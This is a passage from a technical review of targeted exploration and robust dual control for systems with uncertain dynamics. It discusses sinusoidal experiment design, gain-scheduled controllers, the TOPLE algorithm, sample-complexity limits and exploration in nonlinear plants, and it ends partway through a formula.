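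Δ = (Â − A)Φₓ + (B̂ − B)Φᵤ.

The true plant is stable if this loop amplifies signals by a factor below 1 at every frequency. The 2004 theorem behind the original program also converts this condition into a matrix inequality that contains D and covers all models in the region. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the program may reject some safe controllers.

The scalar plant illustrates the trade-off in this objective. Its certainty-equivalent gain is −1, which satisfies the stability condition if the entry of D⁻¹ for b is below about 0.63. The optimistic design therefore uses −1, while the worst-case design uses −1.2.

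| Entry for b | Design | Gain | Cost if the estimates are right | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | optimistic | −1.0 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| 0.09 | worst-case | −1.2 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| 0.60 | optimistic | −1.0 | 1.32 | 33.6 |
| 0.60 | worst-case | −1.2 | 1.38 | 10.9 |

The optimistic design carries little risk when the region is small. Near the stability limit, however, its worst-case cost is three times that of the worst-case design, and it grows without bound as the entry approaches 0.63. Guaranteeing stability keeps the average cost finite but sets no useful limit on it.

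The new objective also changes the reason to explore. Because the program keeps the estimates fixed, exploration has value only if the stability condition rules out the certainty-equivalent controller. In the scalar plant, exploration would have no value under the optimistic program until the entry for b exceeded 0.63. Umenberger and Schön therefore describe the targets as the parameters that prevent certainty equivalence from stabilizing the plant.

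The controller explores by changing the feedback so that the plant's own disturbances excite the useful directions, without adding random noise. The program predicts the resulting data from the estimated model and replaces the prediction with a linear lower bound. This avoids the inflated predictions that the worst-case covariance produces in the 2019 program, although the true plant may still vary less than the estimated model predicts.

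Umenberger and Schön tested the method on a simulated plant with two states and two inputs, in 1,000 repetitions. Exploration took up 10 of the 100 steps. The true plant is stable and the cost function penalizes inputs heavily, so the best controller applies very little input. Applying none at all would raise the cost by only about 3% over optimal control.

But the initial data came from just ten runs of six steps, and a rough calculation shows that the credible region typically contains unstable plants. The stability condition then forces the controller to use heavily penalized inputs that the true plant doesn't need. Data that rule out the unstable plants remove the need for these inputs, so the example suits the method well.

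The comparison included a controller that met the same stability condition without exploring, and a greedy method that added noise to that controller. Umenberger and Schön adjusted the noise afterwards so that greedy exploration had exactly the same cost on the true plant as targeted exploration. In the second phase, the greedy method had a slightly lower cost than the method without exploration, but the reduction was smaller than the cost of the noise. The targeted method had a significantly lower cost in the second phase and the lowest total cost. Judging by the scale of the plot, its total was at most about 10% lower than the total without exploration.

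This is better evidence for targeting than the 2019 simulation. Both methods had the same exploration cost, and neither added noise in the second phase, so the difference in that phase must come almost entirely from what they had learned. This comparison also shows a benefit on the true plant, unlike the one by Ferizbegovic and colleagues.

### Planning every step of a finite run

Iannelli and colleagues revised a different part of the program, the use of steady-state costs. To show why the length of a run matters, they simulated two stable plants for 100 steps, applying random inputs at first and then switching to a certainty-equivalent controller. The total cost was lowest when the switch came at an intermediate time, because switching early left the controller with a poor model and switching late left little time to use a better one. The best switching time depends on the unknown plant.

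A steady-state cost is an average per step, so it does not by itself account for how long exploration lasts. In Ferizbegovic and colleagues' method, for example, a longer exploration phase yields more data without using more of the budget. The 2019 program does multiply each epoch's average cost by its length, but the engineer still has to choose the epochs.

Iannelli and colleagues instead give each step its own gain K(t) and noise covariance S(t). The state covariance P(t) then has to satisfy

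P(t+1) ≥ (A + BK(t)) P(t) (A + BK(t))′ + B S(t) B′ + σ²I

for every model in the region, and the objective is the sum of the costs over all steps. The information from each step enlarges D for later steps. The program can therefore decide when to explore, for how long, and whether to use feedback or noise. In return, it is much larger. With three states and two inputs there are about 30 unknowns per step, or 3,000 for a run of 100 steps, compared with 16 per epoch in the 2019 program.

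Iannelli and colleagues tested the program on two more simulated plants, with initial data from 100 runs of five steps. In the first plant, disturbances die out quickly. The optimal controller for the estimated model had a cost of about 80 over 100 steps, while a robust controller that could not reduce its uncertainty had a worst-case cost of about 240. The exploring controller varied its feedback for roughly the first 20 steps and added almost no noise. In the second plant, where disturbances last longer and one mode is hard to control, the program used both feedback and noise. Iannelli and colleagues conclude that the program adds random excitation only when it cannot explore well enough through feedback.

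These examples show how the policy behaves. Iannelli and colleagues do not report the exploring controller's total cost or compare the controller with another method that explores, so the examples do not show how much the policy reduces cost.

Planning the whole run in advance also weakens the guarantee. The gains for later steps, unlike the policies that the 2019 program applies, only have to work for a predicted region, which is smaller than the one the data support when the run begins. Unless the engineer updates the plan during the run, those gains are robust only if the experiment supplies as much information as predicted.

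## Sinusoidal experiments whose result is guaranteed in advance

The 2019 program and its revisions can only estimate how much information an experiment will yield. In a series of papers, Janani Venkatasubramanian, Johannes Köhler and their colleagues have developed sinusoidal experiments that are guaranteed in advance to yield a minimum amount.

### Why sinusoids replace random noise

Random noise supplies a different amount of information in each run. If a designer adds noise of variance s² for 100 steps, the squared inputs add up to 100s² on average, but the total in a typical run differs from that by about 14%. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) adds small random perturbations to optimized inputs, because those inputs alone may not excite the plant enough, and proves that the parameter uncertainty then vanishes with high probability over time. But an engineer who has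 to stop after 100 steps needs a bound on the uncertainty at that step.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use the input

u(t) = a₁ cos(2πω₁t) + … + a_L cos(2πω_L t).

The designer chooses the L frequencies and finds the amplitudes by optimization. This fixes the input's contribution to the information matrix in advance. The state's contribution depends on the unknown plant in a simple way. Once the start-up transient has died out, a stable linear plant responds to a sinusoid with another sinusoid of the same frequency, whose complex amplitude is (e^(2πjω)I − A)⁻¹Ba, where j is the imaginary unit. The designer can bound this expression over all models in the credible region.

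For a scalar plant with estimates a = 1.2 and b = 1, D⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 0.09) and input u = −x + e, a constant e (a sinusoid of frequency zero) shifts the average state by b/(1 − a + b) times e. This factor is 1.25 if the estimates are correct and lies between 1.11 and 1.52 for every model in the region. A constant test signal of 2 therefore moves the average state by at least 2.2 if the true model is in the region.

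Noise also contributes to the data at each test frequency. Averaged over T steps, its variance there is only σ²/T, while the sinusoid keeps its full amplitude. The remaining noise could still happen to oppose the signal. If the signal has amplitude s and the noise has amplitude at most n, the squared amplitude of their sum is at least

(1 − ε)s² − ((1 − ε)/ε)n²

for any ε between 0 and 1. The matrix version of this inequality gives

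Σ z(t)z(t)′ ≥ (T/L) [(1 − ε)S − ((1 − ε)/ε)N],

where S comes from the plant's responses to the sinusoids and N from its responses to the noise.

The choice of ε affects how tight the bound is. With s = 1 and n = 0.1, the squared amplitude of the sum cannot be below 0.81. Setting ε = 0.1 gives exactly this bound, but ε = 0.5, which the researchers use in all their tests from 2023 onwards, gives only 0.49. The division by L is also unnecessary, and their later papers avoid it with a sharper argument, which makes the bound ten times larger for ten frequencies.

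The formula is correct for cosines of frequency 0 and 0.5. For any other frequency ω, it is correct if the list also contains the mirror-image frequency 1 − ω with the same amplitude, because cosines of the two frequencies are indistinguishable at whole-numbered steps and the amplitude splits equally between them. Without the mirror image, a cosine uses half the energy and supplies half the information that the formula gives, so an implementer has to multiply its amplitude by √2.

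### A controller for estimates not yet known

A lower bound on the information limits the error that will remain after the experiment, but the new estimates could still fall anywhere in the old credible region. The 2019 program assumes that they will not move. *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) removes this assumption with gain scheduling, which adjusts a controller to measurable changes in the plant. An autopilot, for example, may adjust its gains to the airspeed. Here the measurable quantity is the shift in the estimates.

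Let Δₛ be the difference between the new and the old estimates of [A B], and Δᵤ the error that will remain in the new ones. The plant is then

x(t+1) = Â₀x(t) + B̂₀u(t) + Δₛz(t) + Δᵤz(t) + w(t).

Neither difference is available at the design stage, but the designer will know Δₛ once the experiment is over. The controller can therefore use it:

u(t) = Kₓx(t) + KₛΔₛz(t).

The designer fixes Kₓ and Kₛ before the experiment. Because z contains u, the designer has to solve this equation for u afterward, which gives an ordinary feedback gain that depends on the new estimates.

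In the scalar plant, suppose Kₓ = −1 and Kₛ = −1. If the experiment changes the estimates from 1.2 and 1 to 1.25 and 0.9, the equation gives u = −1.17x, and the closed-loop factor under the new estimates is 1.25 − 0.9 × 1.17 = 0.2, as planned. The controller compensates for the whole shift because one input acts on one state. With fewer inputs than states, it can usually compensate for only part of the shift.

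The design has to meet its performance requirement for every possible shift in the estimates. If the old region has radius r₀ and the new one radius r₁, the estimates could move by as much as r₀ + r₁, and the 2020 method allows for this. The 2023 version projects the new estimates back onto the old region, which limits the shift to r₀ without weakening the bound on the remaining error.

The 2020 method still explored with feedback and random noise, and used the worst-case covariance to forecast the information gained. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues acknowledged that this forecast was not guaranteed, but considered it usually good and noted that the engineer could check it afterwards. They gave no numerical example. The 2023 method combines the gain-scheduled controller with sinusoidal exploration.

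### One program for the experiment and the controller

The engineer first specifies a performance level γ. The controlled plant meets it if the long-run mean of |Cx|² stays below γ²σ², where the matrix C selects or weights the states that matter. Lower levels are better. Unlike the LQR cost, this measure does not penalize control effort.

A single semidefinite program then chooses the amplitudes, a guaranteed information matrix D̄, and the controller parameters. It minimizes the input energy a₁² + … + a_L² (for one input), subject to two requirements:

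- The sinusoids supply at least D̄ for every plant in the initial credible region.
- The gain-scheduled controller achieves the level γ for every permitted shift in the estimates and every remaining error that D₀ + D̄ allows, where D₀ describes the initial knowledge.

The exploration is targeted because D̄ appears in both requirements, so the program uses energy to gain information only where it is needed for the controller to reach γ. The user can also fix the energy and optimize the performance instead.

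The program is not convex, for two reasons. First, the information depends on products of amplitudes, which the method replaces with a linear lower bound that is exact at a guessed set of amplitudes. Solving the program repeatedly, using each solution as the next guess, never increases the energy. Second, three other numbers, including ε, must stay fixed while the solver runs, so the user searches over them in an outer loop. For a plant with four states and one input, solving once took 0.85 seconds, solving repeatedly took 2.74 seconds, and a ten-step search took about 28 seconds.

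The program also needs limits on how far the plant's frequency response can deviate from the estimate. Exact robust-control methods give loose limits, so the researchers used the largest deviations in a random sample of models. Their formula requires sampling about 7,600 models for the test below.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the program has a solution, the controller meets the level γ with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Each δ bounds the probability of one kind of failure: the initial region may not contain the true plant, the noise at the test frequencies may exceed its limit, or the region after the experiment may not contain the true plant. With δ = 1%, the guaranteed probability is 97%, minus a negligible amount for the sampling.

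The proof contains a slip in its allowance for noise. It sets a limit that the noise exceeds with probability δ at each frequency, but then uses this limit as if it held at all L frequencies at once with the same confidence. Replacing δ with δ/L at each frequency fixes this. With four states and ten frequencies, the correction raises the squared limit by 39%.

The theorem also assumes independent Gaussian noise of known variance, a measured state, a Gaussian prior and a plant that is stable without control. Finally, it assumes that the number of steps tends to infinity, because the credible region and the treatment of transients are exact only in that limit. This last assumption is an approximation for an experiment of 100 steps, although the researchers call their method the first tractable solution of the robust dual control problem that needs no approximations or heuristics.

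### The test on a four-state chain

The test plant was a chain of four states with one input. The input acts on the fourth state, which drives the third, and so on to the first. At each step, a state keeps 49% of its value and receives 49% of the value of the state that drives it. Plants of this type are hard to learn because the input has only a weak effect on the far end of the chain.

The experiment lasted 100 steps and used sinusoids at ten frequencies. The target was enough information about the first state to make that state's entry of D̄ at least 10⁶. The sinusoids met the target in all ten trials at each of five levels of initial uncertainty. Gaussian white noise of the same energy yielded about a tenth as much information, and the amount varied considerably from trial to trial.

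Most of that advantage may come from the choice of frequency. The chain passes slow signals and suppresses fast ones. A constant input puts about 8.7 times as much energy into the first state as white noise of the same energy, which is close to the reported factor of ten. Filtering the noise to remove its fast components would recover part of the difference without solving an optimization problem. The test compared the method only with white noise, so it does not show how much the optimization adds.

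The researchers then examined what performance they could guarantee, using one fixed initial estimate and weighting all four states equally. The table also lists the performance level without control, which follows directly from the plant's matrices.

| Controller | Level γ | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller with perfect knowledge | 2.65 | the true plant |
| No control | 2.93 | the true plant |
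| Robust controller without exploration | 3.05 | every plant in the region |
| Gain-scheduled controller after exploration | about 2.85 | every permitted plant |

Lower guaranteed levels required more exploration energy, and no amount of energy brought the guarantee below about 2.85. Exploration closed half the gap between the robust controller and one designed with perfect knowledge. The rest of the gap remains partly because the method uses a single matrix to certify performance for all possible shifts, as the 2019 program does for all models. After the experiment, the engineer can redesign the controller with the new data, which may improve on the guaranteed level.

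Even perfect control improves on no control by only 9% in this example, and the guaranteed level after exploration is about 3% below the uncontrolled one. The designer could not have known in advance that the gains would be this small, since the initial region contains plants that behave worse. The figures are calculated guarantees, and the paper does not report how the gain-scheduled controller performed on the plant after an experiment.

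### Disturbances that need not be random

Independent noise is a poor model of friction, neglected dynamics or a slightly nonlinear spring, because these errors depend on the state and so don't average out. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes only that the sum of the squared disturbances over the experiment is at most a known number γ_w. Within that bound, the disturbances can be arbitrary, even adversarial.

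The credible region becomes the set of all models that explain the data with disturbances inside the budget. There is no failure probability, but the set need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the true plant is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the disturbance w(t) equals 0.05x(t) at every step. The data are then identical to those from an undisturbed plant with a coefficient of 0.55 on x(t). If the squared state averages 4, this disturbance has an average energy of 0.01 per step. With a budget of 0.01 per step, an error of 0.05 in the coefficient therefore remains undetectable however long the experiment lasts.

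Larger inputs reduce the error that a disturbance can hide. If the designer doubles the input and the squared state rises to 16, the same disturbance budget can hide an error of at most 0.025. An engineer can replace a short, strong experiment with a longer, gentler one when the noise is independent, but not when the disturbance has a fixed budget per step.

The squared size of the set is proportional to the disturbance budget γ_w minus the squared error left by the least-squares fit. The data can still shrink the set, but only if the disturbances use up most of the budget in a way that no model explains, because the remainder then allows only a small parameter error. If the engineer has set the budget too generously, the set stays large.

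Longer experiments may therefore gain little, and Peregudin and Dinh (2026) show when this happens in *Minimal Experiments for Robust Stabilization*. They also let the squared error bound grow in proportion to the experiment's length, but their goal is a stabilizing gain rather than accurate parameters. For n states and m inputs, the shortest input sequence that works for every controllable plant has mn + 1 steps if the state measurements are exact, and m(n + 1) if they contain errors. A three-state chain with one input needs four steps, a pulse followed by three zeros.

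On broad classes of plants, these sequences tolerate a fixed fraction of the error that any experiment could tolerate, even one of unlimited length designed with knowledge of the plant. Plants that respond slowly are an exception. If the state changes by only a fraction h per step and the input reaches part of the state indirectly, the experiment needs on the order of 1/h steps to achieve such a fraction. Sampling the same machine ten times as fast therefore requires about ten times as many steps.

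Venkatasubramanian and colleagues aim for accurate parameter estimates, not just stabilization. The user specifies the required accuracy as a matrix, and the program finds the lowest-energy sinusoids that guarantee it for every plant in the initial set and every disturbance within the energy budget. They tested the method on a simulated pair of masses joined by springs and dampers, with a force applied to the second mass. Each mass was also subject to a nonlinear friction force that levels off at high speed. Because this friction force is bounded, its total energy is bounded too, so the method can treat it as a disturbance.

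An earlier conference paper, *Towards targeted exploration for non-stochastic disturbances* (2023), compared the approach with the 2023 stochastic design on a simple plant with unmodelled nonlinearities. The parameter error was 0.0257 with the approach and 0.0389 with the stochastic design.

In the 100-step two-mass test, the sinusoids met the accuracy target at all eight levels of initial uncertainty. Their guaranteed error bound was about half that of a comparison input with the same energy spread equally over the same 20 frequencies. The comparison input's cosines had equal amplitudes and the same sign, so they cancelled except at every twentieth step, effectively leaving five isolated pulses.

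The target, however, was much looser than what the designer already knew. It required the error in all 20 parameters together, measured as the square root of the summed squares, to be at most 1, but the method started from a set that already limited this error to 0.01. Even the strictest target in a separate test was 0.32. The method also works only if the initial uncertainty is small enough. The results show that the program can be solved and that its bound holds, but not that a designer would learn anything from running it.

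Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit this plant poorly. The derivation neglects transients, but the plant's slowest oscillation shrinks by only 0.4% per step, so about two-thirds of a start-up transient remains after 100 steps. The theorem also requires a stable plant. Raising every entry of A by 0.4% makes this one unstable, and at the largest initial uncertainty the designer's set includes such plants.

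### Guarantees for experiments of finite length

Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and Allgöwer (2025), in *Beyond Asymptotics*, replace the assumption of an infinitely long experiment with an error bound that holds for any number of steps, and they explicitly bound the transient. They return to random disturbances but require only that extreme values be no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution, which also covers uniform noise. The resulting program guarantees a chosen parameter accuracy with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

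They tested it on a three-state version of the chain, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and δ = 5%. The experiments lasted from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ steps. At a thousand steps per second, the shortest would take about 116 days and the longest more than 30,000 years. Transients noticeably increased the required energy in experiments shorter than about 10¹¹ steps, even though a disturbance in this plant practically disappears within 20 steps.

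The shortest experiment again had a target total parameter error of at most 1. A standard Gaussian calculation suggests that 100 steps, with random inputs no larger than the noise, would keep the error below about 0.5 with 95% probability. The guaranteed design is therefore about a hundred million times longer than the task seems to require. The initial knowledge already limited the error to 0.03, and only the two longest experiments had stricter targets.

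The excess comes from the derivation's bound on the transient, which is proportional to the size of the input. A stronger input therefore raises both the signal and this bound. Below a certain experiment length, no input satisfies the conditions, however large.

The allowance for noise is just as pessimistic. The proof bounds the total energy of the noise, which grows with the number of steps, and then assumes all of it could fall on a test frequency. In the 2023 analysis, the random noise at each frequency becomes weaker as the experiment gets longer, but here the bound on it stays constant. In the shortest experiment, this allowance is more than a hundred million times larger than the term that contains the required accuracy, so the required accuracy has almost no effect on how much energy the program requires.

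These lengths result from the proof rather than the plant. The paper shows that a guarantee for finite experiments is possible and that designers can account for transients explicitly, but an engineer could not use the present bounds to plan a real experiment. The 2023 method gives usable lengths, but at those lengths its guarantee is only approximate.

The two extensions also differ from the 2023 method in that they guarantee a user-chosen accuracy for the parameters without calculating how that accuracy affects control performance. In both examples, the user asked for equal accuracy in every parameter, which is the general reduction of uncertainty that targeted exploration is meant to avoid. An engineer could derive the accuracy matrix from a control objective, as in application-oriented experiment design, or combine the program with a gain-scheduled controller. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues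 suggest the second option but do not carry it out.

### How far the state may stray during the experiment

The researchers call these designs robust because the guaranteed information holds for every plant in the initial region. This report has so far also required robust exploration to perform acceptably during the experiment, for which the designs give a weaker guarantee.

All the sinusoidal designs assume that the plant is stable without control, because the engineer applies the test signal without feedback. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that this restriction could be removed with a feedback gain that stabilizes every plant in the initial region. Such a gain may not exist, as in the earlier example of the scalar plant with an entry of 0.81 for b.

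Even on a stable plant, the program minimizes input energy without limiting the state. In the four-state test, an entry of 10⁶ in the information matrix, with 100 steps and 99% confidence, requires the first state to have a root-mean-square value of about 610. This is more than 350 times the standard deviation of 1.7 that noise gives it in normal operation, and it requires inputs with a root-mean-square value of at least 720. These values cause no problems in a linear simulation, but a physical machine would saturate or break long before reaching them, and the linear model would become inaccurate even sooner.

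The energy limit does not cap peaks either, because it applies to the average, although the 2023 paper describes it as a limit at each time step. All the cosines reach their maximum together at the first step, so with ten equal amplitudes the first input is 3.2 times the root-mean-square value. Changing the signs of some sinusoids lowers the peak without affecting the energy or the information bound.

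The 2020 method offered better protection during exploration. It explored with a feedback gain that stabilized every plant in the region, and it minimized the worst-case LQR cost during exploration. However, it did not guarantee the information that the experiment would yield. The sinusoidal method guarantees this but minimizes input energy instead of worst-case cost. A designer could probably restore some protection by constraining how far the sinusoids move the state, since the limits on the plant's frequency response also bound the effect of each sinusoid on the state, but none of the papers includes such a constraint.

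Model predictive control can also limit the state. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) reserves part of the input range for exploration and chooses the inputs that maximize a measure of information while keeping the predicted state inside a tube around the planned trajectory. The prediction uses the current parameter estimates, so the tube must be wide enough to allow for their errors.

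## When directed excitation beats random noise

An engineer who will run one experiment and then install a fixed controller cares about how well that controller performs, so a bound on regret is little help. In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) work out which experiment leads to the best controller and how much better that experiment is than random noise.

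The learner runs one continuous experiment of T steps on a stable linear plant, with the average input power |u(t)|² limited to γ². It then commits to a controller. The performance measure is that controller's excess cost over the best controller, and it doesn't include costs incurred during the experiment. The theory covers any task whose cost and best decision vary smoothly with the model. LQR is the main example, and another is estimating a few chosen parameters, such as the gain of one actuator.

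### From model error to control cost

Let θ list the entries of A and B, and let δ be the error in the estimate of θ. Under certainty equivalence, a small error shifts the gain by about Gδ, where G holds the derivatives of the optimal gain with respect to the parameters. As before, the loss is quadratic in this shift:

excess cost ≈ ½(Gδ)′M(Gδ) = δ′Hδ, with H = ½G′MG,

where M holds the second derivatives of the cost with respect to the gain. The approximation is off by at most a constant times |δ|³. (Wagenmaker and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which matters only to someone who wants to predict the actual cost.)

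After T steps, the least-squares error has a covariance of about (σ²/T)Γ⁻¹. Here Γ is the information matrix divided by T, with one copy for each row of [A B]. Averaging δ′Hδ over the error gives

expected excess cost ≈ (σ²/T) tr(HΓ⁻¹).

H depends on the task and Γ on the experiment, so the best experiment within the budget minimizes tr(HΓ⁻¹). Replacing H with the identity matrix gives the classical design that minimizes the overall parameter error.

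In the scalar plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the excess cost is about 1.64(0.90Δa − 0.74Δb)², where Δa and Δb are the errors in the two estimates. If both estimates are too high by 0.1, the excess cost is about 0.0005. If the estimate of a is too high by 0.1 and the estimate of b is too low by 0.1, it is about 0.044, nearly 100 times as much, although the overall error is the same.

The benefit of targeting depends on the weights in H. Suppose the plant has d directions that are equally easy to excite, with weights h₁ to h_d and no interaction between them. Spreading the energy evenly gives a loss proportional to d(h₁ + … + h_d). The best allocation gives each direction energy in proportion to the square root of its weight, which reduces the loss to (√h₁ + … + √h_d)² on the same scale. With one weight of 100 and nine of 1, the loss falls from 1,090 to 361, a factor of about three. The factor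 can't exceed d, and approaches d only if a single direction matters.

### The TOPLE algorithm and its bounds

The best experiment depends on the plant, which the learner doesn't know. Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, TOPLE (Task-OPtimaL Experiment design), therefore refines the experiment as it learns:

1. Excite the plant with white noise for a short first epoch.
2. Fit A and B by least squares to all the data so far.
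3. Find the periodic input that minimizes tr(HΓ⁻¹) on the estimated plant.
4. Apply this input for an epoch twice as long as the last, adding white noise that uses half of the power budget. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 isn't convex in the input, so TOPLE drops a rank-one requirement at each frequency, much as MPC-X did on the distillation column. Here the relaxation loses nothing, because TOPLE can split a higher-rank solution into several ordinary inputs and apply them one after another, which gives the same average information. The relaxed problem is simple enough to solve by gradient descent, without a general semidefinite programming solver.

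For large T, the excess cost of the final controller is, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ now being a failure probability), at most

480 σ² log(72(n² + nm)/δ) Φ/T,

plus terms that shrink faster, where Φ is the smallest value of tr(HΓ⁻¹) that the power budget allows. No method, with or without feedback during the experiment, can have an expected excess cost below σ²Φ/(64T), again up to smaller terms, on every plant in a small neighbourhood of the true one.

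Both bounds contain Φ, so it is the right measure of how hard the task is on a particular plant. But for five states and five inputs at 95% confidence, they differ by a factor of more than 300,000, so they can't establish, for example, that TOPLE beats white noise by a factor of ten. Showing that requires calculating tr(HΓ⁻¹) for both experiments or running simulations. For a fixed experiment, the bounds differ by a factor of only about 150 in the same example.

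The bounds for a fixed experiment also show that certainty equivalence is optimal up to such factors once T is large, but it is still not a robust design. The upper bound holds only with high probability, not on average, because an unlucky data record may produce a controller that destabilizes the plant and so has infinite cost.

### Comparison with three other experiments

Wagenmaker and colleagues compare TOPLE with three alternatives on two families of plants with d states and d inputs. The first alternative minimizes the overall parameter error, the second minimizes the error in the least-known direction, and the third uses Gaussian noise with the best covariance for the task. In the first family, one state keeps a fraction ρ of its value from step to step and the others keep nothing. In the second, all the states keep a fraction ρ, but one has a much higher weight in the cost. The table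 shows how the excess cost grows as ρ approaches 1, omitting constants and the common factor σ²/(γ²T).

| Experiment | One slow state | All states slow, one costly |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLE | d²/(1−ρ)² | 1/(1−ρ)⁴ |
| Least overall error | d²/(1−ρ)² + d/(1−ρ)^(5/2) | d/(1−ρ)⁴ |
| Least error in the worst direction | d²/(1−ρ)² + d/(1−ρ)³ | d/(1−ρ)⁴ |
| Best Gaussian noise | 1/(1−ρ)³ | d²/(1−ρ)⁴ |

In the first family, the slow state responds strongly to excitation, so it is easy to learn. The general-purpose designs therefore use most of their energy on the other states. But the effects of poor control also accumulate in the slow state, where most of the cost arises. With five states and ρ = 0.99, according to the formulas, minimizing overall error gives 3 times TOPLE's loss, and minimizing the worst error gives 21 times.

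In the second family, the factor-d advantage holds only if the states are slow enough. The table omits a further term from the derivation, d²/(1−ρ)³. With ten states and ρ = 0.99, including this term lowers the advantage over the general-purpose designs from a factor of 10 to about 5.5.

The researchers simulated both families for 60,000 steps and found the predicted differences. They also tried a less contrived plant, a chain of five states in which each keeps 80% of its value. They chose the input matrix and cost weights at random 15 times and ran each choice 15 times. TOPLE had the lowest average loss. The comparison put TOPLE at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers designed the competing experiments using the true plant, while TOPLE had to estimate it.

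### Why naive exploration can still be optimal

Simchowitz co-wrote both this theory and the earlier proof that naive exploration is optimal. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only how regret grows on the hardest plants, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues ignore performance during the experiment and study the constant for one particular plant.

Keeping regret low is a poor way to obtain a good final controller. A learner whose regret is at most R provably ends up, on some plant close to the nominal one, with a controller whose excess cost is at least of order m²n/R. If regret is of order √T, the excess cost is at least of order 1/√T, whereas a dedicated experiment achieves order 1/T.

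On the scalar plant, noise of variance 0.0017, the low-regret choice for 10,000 steps, yields a controller with an excess cost of about 0.0028 per step. Noise of variance 1 reduces that excess by a factor of 40, to about 0.00007. But the stronger noise adds about 15,800 to the cost of the experiment, compared with 27 for the weaker noise, so it lowers the total cost only if the new controller then runs for more than about six million steps.

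White noise of fixed power also achieves the 1/T rate on a stable plant, so directing the excitation changes only the constant tr(HΓ⁻¹). In the scalar plant, the improvement is too small to justify the extra effort. If the learner keeps the feedback u = −x and adds a test signal of variance 1, the best single sinusoid has a period of about seven steps and lowers the expected loss by only 15% compared with white noise.

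Slow plants with several states, however, can benefit greatly from directed excitation. On the four-state chain described earlier, a constant input delivered 8.7 times as much energy to the far end as white noise did. If each state kept 99% of its value instead of 49%, the factor would be about 640 once the response had built up.

Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open how to achieve the best constants when the cost of the experiment does count.

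### Chains that noise barely reaches

Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) show in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* how large the constants can become. In their example, each state keeps a fraction ρ < 0.5 of its value and receives the same fraction of the next state's value. Noise enters only at the first and last states. To learn how strongly the second state affects the first, the learner needs the second state to move, but a signal entering at the last state shrinks each time it passes from one state to the next.

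For a class of plants that includes such chains, they prove that no method can guarantee an error in A below ε with probability 1 − δ unless the number of samples is at least

(4^(n−3)/(3ε²)) log(1/δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is over a million samples for ten states and over a trillion for twenty. Collecting a trillion samples at a thousand per second takes more than 30 years. For the plants considered so far, in which noise enters every state directly, the required number of samples grows only polynomially with n.

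Directing the input recovers little of this loss. In a chain of ten states with ρ = 0.25, where the input enters the last state with gain 0.25, white noise of variance 1 moves the second state by about 0.00002, and a constant input of the same power moves it by about 0.00005. The constant input delivers about 7 times as much energy to the second state as white noise, whose energy the chain reduces by a factor of billions. If noise of variance 1 enters the first state, even a learner that knows the structure of the chain needs about 260 billion samples with white-noise input to estimate the last link to within 0.1, and about 39 billion with the constant input.

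Tsiamis and Pappas note that the learner can use more input power instead of more samples, but the input energy then has to grow exponentially with n. Adding actuators helps far more than improving the signal, because the difficulty depends on the controllability index, the number of steps before the inputs and noise can influence every state. In simulations of a similar chain, the number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially when inputs entered at the end and the middle, but only polynomially when they entered at every second state.

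The difficulty of learning the last link often doesn't matter for the task. If the input can hardly move the first state, a controller can hardly improve it either, so that link has a tiny weight in H. An experiment that minimizes the overall error would still put nearly all its effort into the link. A task-weighted criterion is most useful in this case because it leaves the link unlearned.

This may not be possible for an unstable plant. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) constructs a class of plants that are easy to identify, because noise excites all their modes, but that still require exponentially many samples in n to stabilize. Some plants in the class have nearly the same parameters and produce similar data, yet no single controller stabilizes them all. Stabilizing them therefore requires extreme precision, whatever criterion is chosen.

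A designer can at least tell from the data when a plant is hard to learn. *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (2023) computes the set of all models consistent with the data under bounded noise for a three-state chain. The set is much larger when one coupling is 0.00001 instead of 1, so someone designing a robust controller would know that the parameters are still uncertain.

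### Nonlinear plants

On a controllable linear plant, white noise eventually excites every direction, however slowly. On a nonlinear plant it may in practice never reach the states that matter. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, extend the theory to plants of the form

x(t+1) = A φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where φ is a known list of nonlinear functions and A is unknown. The functions may come from physics, as when an engineer knows the form of the drag on a vehicle but not its coefficient.

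Their introductory example has one state and twelve unknown parameters. Two describe an ordinary linear plant. The other ten are the heights of narrow bumps in the dynamics, each of which affects the state only within 0.1 of its centre. The controller must hold the state at the centre of one bump, where the plant pushes the state down by 3 at every step. A controller designed without accounting for this push misses its target by 30 times the bump's half-width, while the other nine bumps make no difference to the controller.

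The researchers compared three ways of exploring. Random inputs failed because the state almost never landed on the right bump. A method that planned its inputs to learn all twelve parameters equally well did reach that bump, but it also visited the nine irrelevant ones and had not found a good controller by the end of the test. The task-driven method soon found a nearly optimal controller. The example deliberately exaggerates the difference, but Wagenmaker and colleagues also report significant gains in numerical experiments on several more realistic systems, including robots.

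The criterion is the same as in the linear case, with φ in place of the state and input in the information matrix. Wagenmaker and colleagues again prove an upper bound on the excess cost and a lower bound with the same dependence on the plant. They assume that some allowed exploration policy excites every function in φ. They also assume that every episode starts from the same state, so someone has to return the machine to that state after each run, even one that goes badly. The user specifies which exploration policies are allowed, for example by limiting input power, but the theory does not require them to be safe.

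If the positions of the bumps were unknown too, the model would no longer be linear in its parameters. For a general model that predicts the next state as f(x, u, θ), the counterpart of the information matrix is the Fisher information,

(1/σ²) Σ J(t)′J(t),

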